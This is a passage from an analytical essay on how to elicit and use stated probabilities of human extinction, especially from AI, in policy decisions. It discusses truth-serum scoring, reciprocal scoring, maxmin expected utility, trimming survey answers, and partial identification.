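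*On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (Schmeidler, Karni and Vind, 1983) derives credences by also using what people would prefer if the probabilities were given. A pollster could ask how much tax each voter would accept *if scientists had established that the chance was exactly 10%*. The first voter should say $110,000 and the second about $1,100. Since the chance is now the same for both, the difference must come from how bad they think extinction is. The pollster can then work back from the $10,000 to credences of 1% and 50%. Questions about action thresholds use a similar idea.

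This works in theory because both voters calculate perfectly. According to *On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (2000), the system of Schmeidler and colleagues depends on an arbitrary choice of hypothetical probability, so it doesn't guarantee a unique credence. A related system does if people's preferences satisfy its conditions, but real respondents' preferences may well not. In the electric shock experiment, the amount people would pay to avoid the shock hardly depended on its probability, so a pollster would infer very different values for the shock depending on the probability she mentioned.

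Baccelli points out that preferences between situations with different probabilities are not choices anyone can make, since a person always acts on the beliefs she has. He thinks the approach is worthwhile despite this, and that any complete solution must go beyond choices. But we studied choices because we didn't trust what people say. If we now have to trust what they say about an imaginary 10% risk, we could perhaps just as well ask for their credence. The best reason to ask about the imaginary risk instead is that a respondent has less to gain by exaggerating when the question fixes the probability, though she can still exaggerate how much she would pay.

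Hypothetical questions can show whether someone like Mr Smith ignores his wife's death because he thinks it impossible or because nothing would matter to him afterwards. In the second case, they still can't show how likely he thinks her death is. A later paper, *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli, 2019), is more optimistic and argues that some models of belief are less exposed to the problem than others. *Elicitation of Subjective Probabilities When the Initial Endowment is Unobservable* (Jaffray and Karni, 1999) offers two kinds of procedure for people whose stakes we can't see. One relies on a limit to how much satisfaction money can bring, and the other first infers the stakes from earlier choices. Both need prizes that are worth something if the event happens, so neither helps with extinction.

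### Borrowing against the end of the world

A bet on extinction can avoid the problem of a worthless prize by paying the pessimist first, while the money is still useful. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave Eliezer Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hadn't ended the world by the start of 2030.

The terms amount to a loan at about 5.5% a year after inflation. To work out what accepting it implies, we need to know his own discount rate i, which is how much less a payment matters to him for each year it is put off, assuming the world survives. He gains if

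100 > (1 − p) × 200 ÷ (1 + i)¹³

At a rate of 2%, he should accept only if his credence is above 35%, but at 5%, a credence of 6% is enough. Someone who pays 20% on a credit card should take the loan even if she thinks extinction is impossible. Offering her a normal loan as a comparison won't separate her credence from her need for cash, because nobody repays a normal loan after extinction either.

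A wager between two people who have already published their opinions also partly serves to advertise those opinions. No published study appears to have tried such loans on a public sample, and doing so would probably be impractical. The pollster would have to lend money to thousands of strangers and collect it years later, and people who expected to default would accept any terms.

### Paying for forecasts of earlier events

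Money is useless after extinction, but researchers can pay for forecasts of events that would come first. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes choosing early warning signs that a panel can check within a few years and arranging them in *conditional trees*. At each branch, forecasters estimate how likely the catastrophe is if a given sign appears and if it doesn't.

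They rate a sign by dividing the difference it makes to forecasters' average estimate by how much the forecasters disagree. Suppose forecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 12% on average if a sign appears and at 2% if it doesn't, with a standard deviation of 5 points in each case. The sign's *evidence ratio* is (12 − 2) ÷ 5, or 2. The ratio would be close to zero for a baseball result, one of their examples of a useless sign.

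The general public could easily take part by forecasting a few AI events for the coming year. The pollster would pay respondents under the quadratic rule when the year ended. Personal stakes would still distort some answers to a limited extent, since a respondent who expects AI to take her job may need the money more if it does.

The drawback is that these payments reward only part of the forecast. Suppose a respondent correctly gives a sign a 30% chance and thinks extinction has a 1% chance if it doesn't appear. If she puts the chance of extinction after the sign at 2%, her overall credence is

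0.3 × 2% + 0.7 × 1% = 1.3%

If she puts it at 40%, her overall credence is 12.7%. She earns the same either way, because the pollster can check only whether the sign appeared, so fear or anger could influence the 40%. A good record on near-term events may make a person's view of extinction more credible, but Karger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knew how quickly the link between early signs and later outcomes weakens.

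### Predicting what other forecasters will say

Karger and colleagues also propose *reciprocal scoring*, which pays forecasters based on an answer that is available the next day. Researchers randomly divide highly accurate forecasters into two teams. Each team estimates, say, the chance of extinction by 2100, and also predicts the other team's median estimate. The closer its prediction, the more it earns. This removes the stakes problem, because the payment depends on the other team's answer and the money is worth the same whether or not humanity later dies out.

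The method should produce honest estimates if the teams can't communicate and each knows only that the other is skilled and trying hard. Each team's best guess at the other's forecast is then the one it reaches by thinking carefully about the question itself. In a 2021 test by Karger and others, forecasters who predicted each other's predictions were often as accurate as forecasters who predicted the events themselves. That is encouraging, but accuracy can only be tested on questions whose answers eventually become known.

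The answer the method rewards also depends on which group a participant has to predict. At the end of the extinction tournament, a participant would have earned the most by answering 0.38% if predicting the superforecasters and 3% if predicting the AI specialists, regardless of the participant's own belief.

A public sample makes this much worse, because the public's answers may reflect more than belief, and respondents may know it. If two groups of ordinary people mostly put the chance of extinction at 0.1% but expect others to say 10%, since AI frightens people, each group will predict 10%. If respondents also give 10% as their own estimate to avoid seeming complacent, both predictions are correct and both groups earn the full reward. Rethink Priorities' survey gives some reason to expect this, because its respondents guessed that the share of people who thought extinction moderately likely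 was twice the share who said so. Karger and colleagues warn that even expert teams may agree because they share a misconception.

### The truth serum

In 2004 the economist and psychologist Drazen Prelec published a method for questions with no checkable answer, the *Bayesian truth serum*. Respondents choose an answer and predict what share of people will choose each option. An answer earns a high score if it turns out to be more common than people predicted:

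score = ln(actual share ÷ predicted share)

where the predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. Respondents earn a separate reward for predicting accurately.

Truth pays because people tend to think their own opinion is more common than others do. This isn't necessarily a bias, since a person's own opinion is a piece of evidence about what people think. Suppose the question is whether the chance of extinction by 2100 is above 10%. People whose honest answer is yes expect 40% to say yes, and people whose honest answer is no expect 15%. If they treat these guesses as exact, and know how the other side guesses, they expect the following scores:

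| Honest answer | Expected score for saying yes | Expected score for saying no |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.59 | −0.21 |
| No | −0.15 | 0.05 |

Each side expects to do better by telling the truth. Someone who thinks the answer is yes expects 40% to say yes, but the other side predicts only 15%, so she expects the average prediction to be about 22%.

In 2012 Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec used the serum in a survey of more than 2,000 psychologists about questionable research practices. Some respondents were told that a donation to charity would depend on the truthfulness of their answers, as scored with the serum. Of these, 1.7% admitted to falsifying data, compared with 0.6% of the others. The donation gave psychologists a reason to admit something they already knew, but a respondent who has never thought about the probability of extinction has no estimate to disclose.

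Bayesian truth serum would be easier to use with a large public sample than reciprocal scoring, because it doesn't need skilled forecasters. The pollster would ask respondents to choose a range, such as "below 0.1%" or "0.1% to 1%", and to estimate how many people would choose each one. Few respondents would follow the logarithms in the scoring formula, so the pollster would probably have to tell them simply that truthful answers earn more.

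The serum can reward a mixed answer as much as it rewards a credence. Suppose the people who say yes in the example have a credence of only 1% but choose "above 10%" because they are frightened. They assume that many others are frightened too, so they expect 40% to say yes, while calm respondents expect 15%. The expected scores are the same as in the table, so the frightened respondents still do best by saying yes.

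## Using mixed answers as probability bounds

Payments don't reliably turn a mixed answer into a credence, so a planner has to decide what to do with poll answers as they are. How much the mixing matters depends on her decision rule. A few inflated answers may hardly change her plans if she uses one best estimate of the probability, but a single inflated answer can determine her choice if she judges every option by the worst probability she admits.

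### The worst prior decides

The rule known as *maxmin expected utility* ranks each option by its expected utility under the least favourable prior in the planner's set. In 1989 Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, gave it a foundation in axioms about preferences. Let f be an option that leads to the outcome f(s) in each state of the world s, let u be the utility of an outcome, and let C be the set of priors. The value of the option is

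J(f) = min over all P in C of ∫ u(f(s)) dP(s)

With only two states, catastrophe and no catastrophe, the integral is an ordinary weighted average of two utilities.

Suppose a precaution costs 2,000 units and removes a tenth of the risk of losing 1,000,000. If the probability of the loss is p, the expected utilities are

without the precaution: −1,000,000p

with the precaution: −2,000 − 900,000p

The precaution is better if 100,000p > 2,000, so it pays above a probability of 2%.

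Suppose the planner's set runs from 0.1% to 5%. Both expected utilities fall as p rises, so 5% is the least favourable prior for both options. At 5% she expects to lose 50,000 without the precaution and 47,000 with it, so she takes it. If the set ran only from 0.1% to 1%, she would expect to lose 10,000 without it and 11,000 with it, and would turn it down. Her decision depends only on whether the upper bound is above 2%.

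Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the set of priors from a person's preferences. They proved that if her preferences satisfy certain axioms, she chooses as though she had such a set. One axiom, *uncertainty aversion*, requires that if she is indifferent between two options, she likes a mixture of them at least as much as either. Someone who knows nothing about a bent coin may be indifferent between betting on heads and betting on tails, but prefer to let a fair coin choose between the bets, because that gives her an even chance of winning however the other coin is bent. The width of her set of priors may therefore reflect her caution as well as her lack of evidence. The theorem doesn't determine which priors a planner *should* include, so using a poll to choose them needs its own defence.

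### Counting severity twice

A respondent who believes the catastrophe has a 0.5% chance of happening might answer 5%, perhaps because she thinks guessing too low would be the worse mistake. The planner then uses her answer as the upper bound.

| Expected utility | Upper bound 0.5% | Upper bound 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Without the precaution | −5,000 | −50,000 |
| With the precaution | −6,500 | −47,000 |

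The precaution is worth taking at the respondent's stated probability but not at her actual credence. The planner had already counted the badness of the catastrophe in the loss of 1,000,000, and by using the inflated answer she counts it again in the probability. Keeping 0.5% and raising the loss to 10,000,000 would have led to the same decision. Perhaps the planner could defend that larger loss, but using the inflated probability lets her act as if it were correct without justifying it.

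Nichols and Zeckhauser made this complaint about American cancer regulation in *The Perils of Prudence* (1986). The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) looked for a "plausible upper bound" on each cancer risk rather than a best estimate, and some observers defended high estimates by saying that people regard cancer as an especially bad way to die. Nichols and Zeckhauser reply that regulators should then give more weight to preventing cancer deaths, without changing the risk estimate. Similarly, they argue that if we care most about the progress of poor pupils when choosing a reading programme, we should value their progress more but not overestimate how much the programme helps them.

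The planner can get the same decision wherever she puts the extra weight, but her choice matters because other people will use her probability for other purposes. A pension fund that used the 5% would be too pessimistic about whether its members will live to collect their pensions, since how terrible extinction would be doesn't affect their chance of surviving.

Small exaggerations also multiply. Nichols and Zeckhauser point out that if a risk is the product of five independent factors and an assessor doubles each one, the estimate will be 32 times too high. A planner might ask the public separately how likely it is that somebody builds a dangerous AI, that its safeguards fail, and that nobody can then stop it. If fear doubles each answer, a true product of 0.5% becomes 4%, which is high enough for the precaution to pass.

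### From zero to certainty

Any large poll, even of specialists, will include people who answer zero and people who are almost certain. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the 1,321 AI researchers who answered one question in the 2023 survey gave probabilities from 0% to 100% for extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power. If a planner includes every answer, her set of probabilities runs from 0% to 100%.

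Under the maxmin rule, she should then give up as much as 100,000 units for the precaution, an extravagant tenth of everything at stake, and the other 1,320 answers make no difference. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* pairs this rule with a stricter one, which ranks one option above another only if its expected utility is at least as high under *every* prior in the set. The answer of zero prevents the stricter rule from favoring any precaution that requires a sacrifice, and the answer of 100% prevents it from favoring going without the precaution, so it makes no recommendation.

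The planner therefore has to trim or summarise the answers, and her method can matter more than the answers. The table uses the researchers' figures, and its last column is 100,000 times the chosen probability.

| Summary of the researchers' answers | Probability | Most the precaution is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Highest answer | 100% | 100,000 |
| Highest answer after dropping the top 5% | 70% | 70,000 |
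| Mean | 16.2% | 16,200 |
| Median | 5% | 5,000 |

A planner who uses the *median* replaces her set of priors with a single number. She assumes that disagreement is noise around a sensible middle view rather than a reason for caution. The median does limit the effect of joke answers, since someone who types 100% as a joke counts no more than someone who sincerely answers 16%. But it doesn't correct a distortion that everybody shares, so if severity inflates every answer tenfold, the median also rises tenfold.

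An analyst who uses *percentile trimming* assumes that the bad answers lie at the ends and that she knows how many there are. Trimming removes sincere extreme beliefs along with joke answers, but keeps an inflated answer of 30%. The result can also change sharply with the share trimmed. In Politico's September poll, 17% chose "almost certain", so dropping the most alarmed 15% leaves the upper bound above 0.9, while dropping 20% lowers it to whatever probability respondents meant by "significant".

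An average treats all respondents as equally likely to be right, and high answers affect it most. If 2.1% of a sample answered 100% as a joke and everyone else sincerely answered zero, the average would be 2.1% and the precaution would pass. The geometric mean gives high answers less influence, but a single zero makes it zero.

Someone in favour of a precaution costing 10,000 could pick the mean, and someone against it could pick the median. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) lists "conflating science and advocacy" among the bad habits of policy analysis, meaning choosing assumptions to reach a predetermined conclusion. The planner can guard against this by publishing her trimming rule before she sees the poll.

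Choosing whom to ask has the same effect as trimming. Kestin and Soares polled their Harvard audience before the talk began, and the median answer was already ten times the researchers' median.

A narrow range isn't necessarily better. When Kauk put the researchers' question to 241 large language models, the median answer was 10% and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. Kauk thinks these answers probably reflect the models' training data, including published expert polls. A planner who used them as priors might just be counting the experts again, with most of their disagreement averaged out.

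### Careless and joking respondents

In its June 2023 poll, Rethink Priorities started with 2,503 people and kept the 2,407 who consented, answered the questions and passed attention checks. These checks catch people who aren't reading, but they can miss someone who reads carefully and answers 100% as a joke.

Few people sincerely hold extreme views, so a small number of careless or joking answers can make up most of the answers at the ends of the scale. Suppose 10 people in a sample of 1,000 sincerely put the probability of extinction above 90%. If 30 others type numbers at random, about 3 of them will also land above 90%, which does little harm. If those 30 all type 100% as a joke instead, they make up three quarters of the answers above 90%.

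The planner can allow for them without knowing who they are. In 1995 Joel Horowitz and Charles Manski studied what a researcher can learn from data when some of it is wrong. They showed, according to *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), that it is possible to put bounds on the mean as long as the probability of a bad observation is below one. Percentiles allow a similar calculation. Let F(t) be the share of all respondents who answer t or less, G(t) the share among serious respondents and H(t) the share among careless ones. If a share λ of the sample is careless,

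F(t) = (1 − λ) × G(t) + λ × H(t)

Suppose λ is at most 5%. At the 90th percentile of the serious answers, G(t) is 0.90. Since H(t) could be anything from 0 to 1, F(t) must lie between 0.855 and 0.905. The figure the planner wants is therefore between the 85.5th and 90.5th percentiles of all the answers, so a few careless people hardly affect this bound. But the *highest* serious answer could be anywhere from the 95th percentile upwards, which for the AI researchers means from 70% to 100%, so a few careless people can make a bound at the maximum meaningless.

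This works only if the problem affects only a small share of respondents. Severity and dread could affect everyone's answer, in which case λ is 1 and the calculation gives no information.

### What a stated probability rules out

Economists call a quantity *partially identified* when the data and the assumptions they are willing to make narrow it to a range but not to a single value. Manski has long argued that economists should report the range in such cases. Stronger assumptions narrow the range but are easier to dispute.

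Let a be a respondent's stated probability and c her credence. If mixing can only raise answers, c lies between 0 and a. If it can multiply or divide them by at most k, c lies between a/k and ka. For someone who answers 5%, this gives:

| Assumption about mixing | Possible credence |
|---|---|
| It can only raise answers | 0% to 5% |
| It can only raise answers, at most tenfold | 0.5% to 5% |
| It can raise or lower answers, at most tenfold | 0.5% to 50% |
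| It can raise or lower answers without limit | 0% to 100% |

In the first row, the answer is an upper bound on her credence but not a lower bound, because someone who privately rules out extinction could have said 5% out of fear. The low answers in a poll are then the useful ones, because a respondent who says 1% must have a credence below the 2% at which the precaution is justified, whereas one who says 5% could be on either side of it. If 55% of a sample answered below 2%, the planner would know that at least 55% held credences too low to justify the precaution, but would not know whether anyone's credence was high enough.

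Severity and moral disapproval mostly seem to raise answers, but other influences may lower them. A respondent may avoid a frightening thought, dislike the proposed remedy or round a small number down to zero. If every answer were an upper bound on the respondent's belief, the 13% who would tell Rethink Priorities exactly zero would have to be certain that AI will not cause extinction. Some may be, but anyone who rounded down thinks the probability is higher than her answer.

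If answers can err in both directions, the planner needs to know how large the error can be, and no experiment on extinction has established a limit. In the poisoned orchard experiment, estimates moved by a few percentage points, but participants could see roughly how many trees were bad. In the forecasting tournament, changing the format alone moved the median by a factor of 600,000. If k is 600,000, an answer of 5% is compatible with any credence from about 1 in 12 million to certainty. That k is probably too large, since the planner can keep the format fixed, but she would still need a reason to set k at ten rather than a thousand.

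Manski sees a social advantage in weak assumptions, because people who disagree about stronger ones can still accept the conclusions that follow from them. For example, a planner who believes that fear has inflated the answers tenfold and one who believes that denial has lowered them tenfold can agree on the third row of the table.

### When everyone could be wrong

The bounds so far apply only to what people *believe*. The planner ultimately wants to know how likely the catastrophe is, given the best available evidence, and that probability could be higher than an upper bound on the public's credences.

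Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why even a careful expert's low figure provides no such ceiling. Suppose a report calculates that the probability of a disaster is 1 in a billion. That is the probability *if the report's argument is sound*. Let X be the disaster and A the soundness of the argument. Then

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

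If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if it is, the total probability of disaster is just over 1 in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Flaws are not rare. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 medical papers if all papers were scrutinized equally, and many errors never lead to a retraction.

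The same applies to public opinion. Everyone might sincerely put the chance of extinction from AI at 1 in 30 million because they assume someone could always switch off a dangerous system. If the planner thinks there is a 1% chance that this assumption is false, and a 5% chance of extinction if it is, her own estimate should be at least 0.05%, about 15,000 times the public's. Polling a million people doesn't help if they all rely on the same assumption. Ord and colleagues note that a second argument reduces the danger of error if it is independent of the first.

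The correction lowers very high answers. Someone might be 99% sure of extinction when she should allow a 20% chance that her reasoning is flawed, and a 5% chance of extinction if it is. She should then answer about 80%. So a lower bound on what people believe isn't a lower bound on the probability either.

### Letting people answer with a range

Respondents may have no single probability to report. Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari added questions about dementia to the 2016 wave of the Health and Retirement Study for *Precise or Imprecise Probabilities?* (2019). About 1,250 older Americans gave their percent chance of developing dementia, then said whether the number was exact or rounded. Those who had rounded could answer again, with a range if they liked, such as "less than 20 percent" or "between 30 and 40 percent".

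Nearly half of respondents (46.5%) ended up giving a range. The median width was 20 percentage points, and at least a tenth of the ranges were 80 points wide or more. A sizeable share of the people who gave ranges had first given a number outside them. Respondents with precise beliefs tended to overstate very small probabilities at first, compared with their later answers. If that also happens with extinction, the people who consider it least likely will overstate its probability when asked only once, even if they aren't afraid of it.

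The follow-up questions also test the usual assumption that round numbers reflect rounding or ignorance. Of those who first answered 0%, 73.3% said they meant exactly that, so a planner can't assume that zeros are rounded. Those who answered 50% were hardly more likely than anyone else to give a range (47.6%). This is some evidence against treating every 50 as "I don't know", although people know far more about old age than about human extinction.

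A range is already a small set of priors, but combining many ranges is awkward. If the planner includes every value in anyone's range, her set becomes even wider than before. If she includes only the values in everyone's range, she will probably have none, because one person's "1% to 3%" doesn't overlap with another's "10% to 40%".

The planner can do better by comparing each range with the 2% at which the precaution becomes worthwhile. Suppose 20 of 100 respondents give ranges entirely above 2%, 35 give ranges entirely below it and 45 give ranges that include it. If the ranges reflect what respondents believe, between 20% and 65% of the sample could favour the precaution based on their credences. The planner can then see how far public belief supports the precaution without making anyone invent a precise number.

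For extinction, the examples in the question would have to include much smaller chances, such as "less than 1 in a million". Asking for a range also doesn't prevent mixed answers. A frightened respondent can raise both ends, so a range of 5% to 30%, which looks like uncertainty, may reflect as much dread as a single answer of 15%.

### Should the answers enter the set?

A planner could leave public polls out of the risk assessment. Nichols and Zeckhauser give a good reason to do so when they distinguish *assessing* a risk from *managing* it. When scientists estimate the risk and officials separately decide what to do, officials can't adjust the estimate to suit a policy, and voters can see which choices are about values. If the assessment includes poll answers that mix beliefs about the risk with views on what to do about it, it loses this advantage.

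Consistency is also a problem, because a quarter of YouGov's respondents in 2023 thought an alien invasion at least somewhat likely to end the human race. The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours judged in *The public is more concerned about AI causing extinction than we thought* that the American public had a mix of more and less plausible concerns. A planner who accepts the public's answers about AI but not those about aliens is relying on her own view of which fears are plausible, and might as well use that view directly.

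But leaving out the public doesn't remove the mixing. The researchers' answers still range from 0% to 70% after trimming, and specialists also have careers, fears and policy preferences. A planner would need evidence that specialists' answers are less mixed to exclude laypeople on those grounds. Specialists' greater knowledge is a better reason to exclude laypeople, though it is also a reason to give the public's answers less weight rather than none.

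Someone who doesn't trust the numbers may still trust their order. If every respondent inflates every threat by the same factor, AI is still ranked correctly against nuclear war. The planner could then combine that ranking with an estimate from another source. If specialists could show that the probability of extinction from nuclear war is at most 0.5%, and the public correctly ranks AI below it, then the probability for AI is also at most 0.5%. From the ranking alone, she can't determine whether either risk is above 2%.

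The ranking of threats is reliable only if people overstate each risk by a similar factor. Nichols and Zeckhauser describe two substances, A and B, where A is twice as dangerous as B. If assessors overstate A's risk by a factor of two and B's by a factor of ten, B appears two and a half times as dangerous as A. The public could likewise rank AI and nuclear war in the wrong order if it dreads one more than the other.

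Others would accept the answers after *correcting* them. The experiments described earlier could measure how much severity or disapproval raises stated probabilities, and the planner could subtract that amount. This would address the fairness argument, since the aim is to recover what the people at risk believe. She would also have to publish the size of the correction, which would make her assumptions visible.

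Experiments measure average effects, but the maxmin rule depends on the highest answers. Suppose a story about a greedy owner raises the average by 3 points. If everyone's answer rose by 3 points, a 90% answer becomes 87% after correction and the planner's upper bound hardly changes. But the same 3-point rise could also come from 3% of people jumping from about zero to 100% while nobody else moved, in which case the highest answers may all reflect anger. Looking at the whole distribution would help, but no experiment shows which of the people at 100% would have said so anyway. A correction is therefore more credible for a median than for a bound.

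The remaining possibility is to treat concern as evidence about *values*. In the framework Manski describes, values determine what counts as social welfare, while science determines what is known about a policy's effects. Economists who study policy in democracies try to reflect the population's values, and sometimes survey people's preferences to learn them. On this view, Quinnipiac's 73% may help to decide how bad a loss is or how cautious the government should be, but it doesn't belong in the set of priors.

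In the example, the precaution pays above a probability of

2,000 ÷ (0.1 × loss)

If citizens regard the loss as 5,000,000 rather than 1,000,000, the threshold falls from 2% to 0.4%, and the precaution passes even at a credence of 0.5%. Opponents can then argue about whether the loss is five times as bad, rather than about a probability that nobody holds.

Citizens may also have views about the decision rule. People who would bear a catastrophe might reasonably want the government to plan for the worst credible estimate, and others might prefer the average. If a pollster asked them which they want, their answers would give the government a democratic reason to adopt or reject the maxmin rule, but the priors would still come from evidence.

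The same double counting can happen in reverse. Concern rises with likelihood as well as severity, so a planner who raises the loss because people are concerned may be counting twice their belief that extinction is likely. She should ask how bad extinction would be *if it happened*. She should also avoid raising the loss, widening the set and adopting the maxmin rule all in response to the same poll, because each makes her more cautious. With those safeguards, this seems the best use for most existing polls, which ask about concern and policy more often than about numerical probability.

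### Is a wide set the safe choice?

Someone may object that this care is misplaced, because humanity could die out if the planner wrongly leaves 0.9 out of her set, whereas she wastes some money if she wrongly includes it. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price 2023) defends the principle that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. Price quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas, who observes that emergency rooms accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack. On this view, the burden of proof should fall on those who want to dismiss the danger.

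The principle is sound, but the planner's calculation already includes it. If the loss is a thousand times greater, the precaution is justified at a probability a thousand times smaller. A low threshold justifies acting on a small probability, but it doesn't justify recording a larger one. Price suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about 1 in 10 million flights, as a very crude threshold for acceptable risk from AI. The public's 2% in the forecasting tournament is far above that threshold and its 1 in 30 million is below it, so even someone who accepts Price's threshold needs to know what the answers mean.

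Price also addresses the objection that a sufficiently terrible threat, however unlikely, could justify forbidding almost anything. He answers that any practical response must rely on the expertise of the people raising the concern, and that the probabilities claimed for AI are far from tiny. His answer supports listening to specialists, but it doesn't support letting the most alarmed member of the public set the upper bound.

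A wide set can also block beneficial action. In its strongest forms, the precautionary principle requires regulation even without proof that an activity is likely to cause significant harm. Sunstein (2003) objects in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that the principle then "leads in no directions at all", because every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk.

The maxmin rule has the same difficulty. Suppose a halt to AI development would prevent extinction by AI but also prevent the invention of a vaccine needed to stop an equally deadly pandemic. If the planner's probabilities for both disasters run from 0% to 100%, each option has a worst case of −1,000,000. The rule ranks them equally, so an administrative cost of one unit would decide between them. If she instead takes the range for AI from a poll with answers as high as 100%, and the range for the pandemic from specialists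 who say 0% to 1%, the worst case is −1,000,000 with development and −10,000 with a halt. The rule now favors the halt by a wide margin, but only because she collected the two ranges differently.

Regulators have come close to this mistake. When the EPA tightened its limit on lead in petrol in 1985, critics argued that this would increase emissions of benzene, which causes cancer. Nichols and Zeckhauser explain that the agency had estimated the benzene risk by extrapolating from workers exposed to concentrations over 1,000 times higher, while its estimate for lead covered only effects documented at or near actual exposures. Comparing the two estimates could have blocked a measure that might prevent 5,000 deaths a year. That didn't happen because even the inflated benzene risk was small (fewer than four cases a year from service stations), and further analysis suggested that benzene emissions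 would probably fall.

Fear of blame can make the imbalance worse. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015) argue in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks* that the US Food and Drug Administration worries too much about approving a harmful drug and too little about delaying a useful one, partly because it wants to avoid blame. A planner who uses the highest poll answer can similarly defend herself against the charge of ignoring the public's fears.

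Nichols and Zeckhauser would replace upper bounds with expected values. In one of their examples, chemical A carries a 1 in 10,000 risk of cancer for each year of exposure. Chemical B has a 95% chance of being harmless and a 5% chance of carrying a risk of 1 in 1,000. A planner who looks only at the worst case chooses A, although B's expected risk is 1 in 20,000, half of A's. A defender of maxmin can reply that this calculation assumes somebody can justify the 95%. It isn't clear that anyone can justify such a figure for extinction by AI, which is why the planner wanted a set of priors. But that doesn't mean she should include every number a respondent has given.

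A wide set of probabilities does the least harm when the precaution is inexpensive and easy to reverse. If an inspection costs 10 units and also removes a tenth of the risk, its expected benefit exceeds its cost at any probability above 0.01%. The superforecasters' 0.38% is well above that, so the planner can order the inspection without deciding what the public's 100% answers mean.
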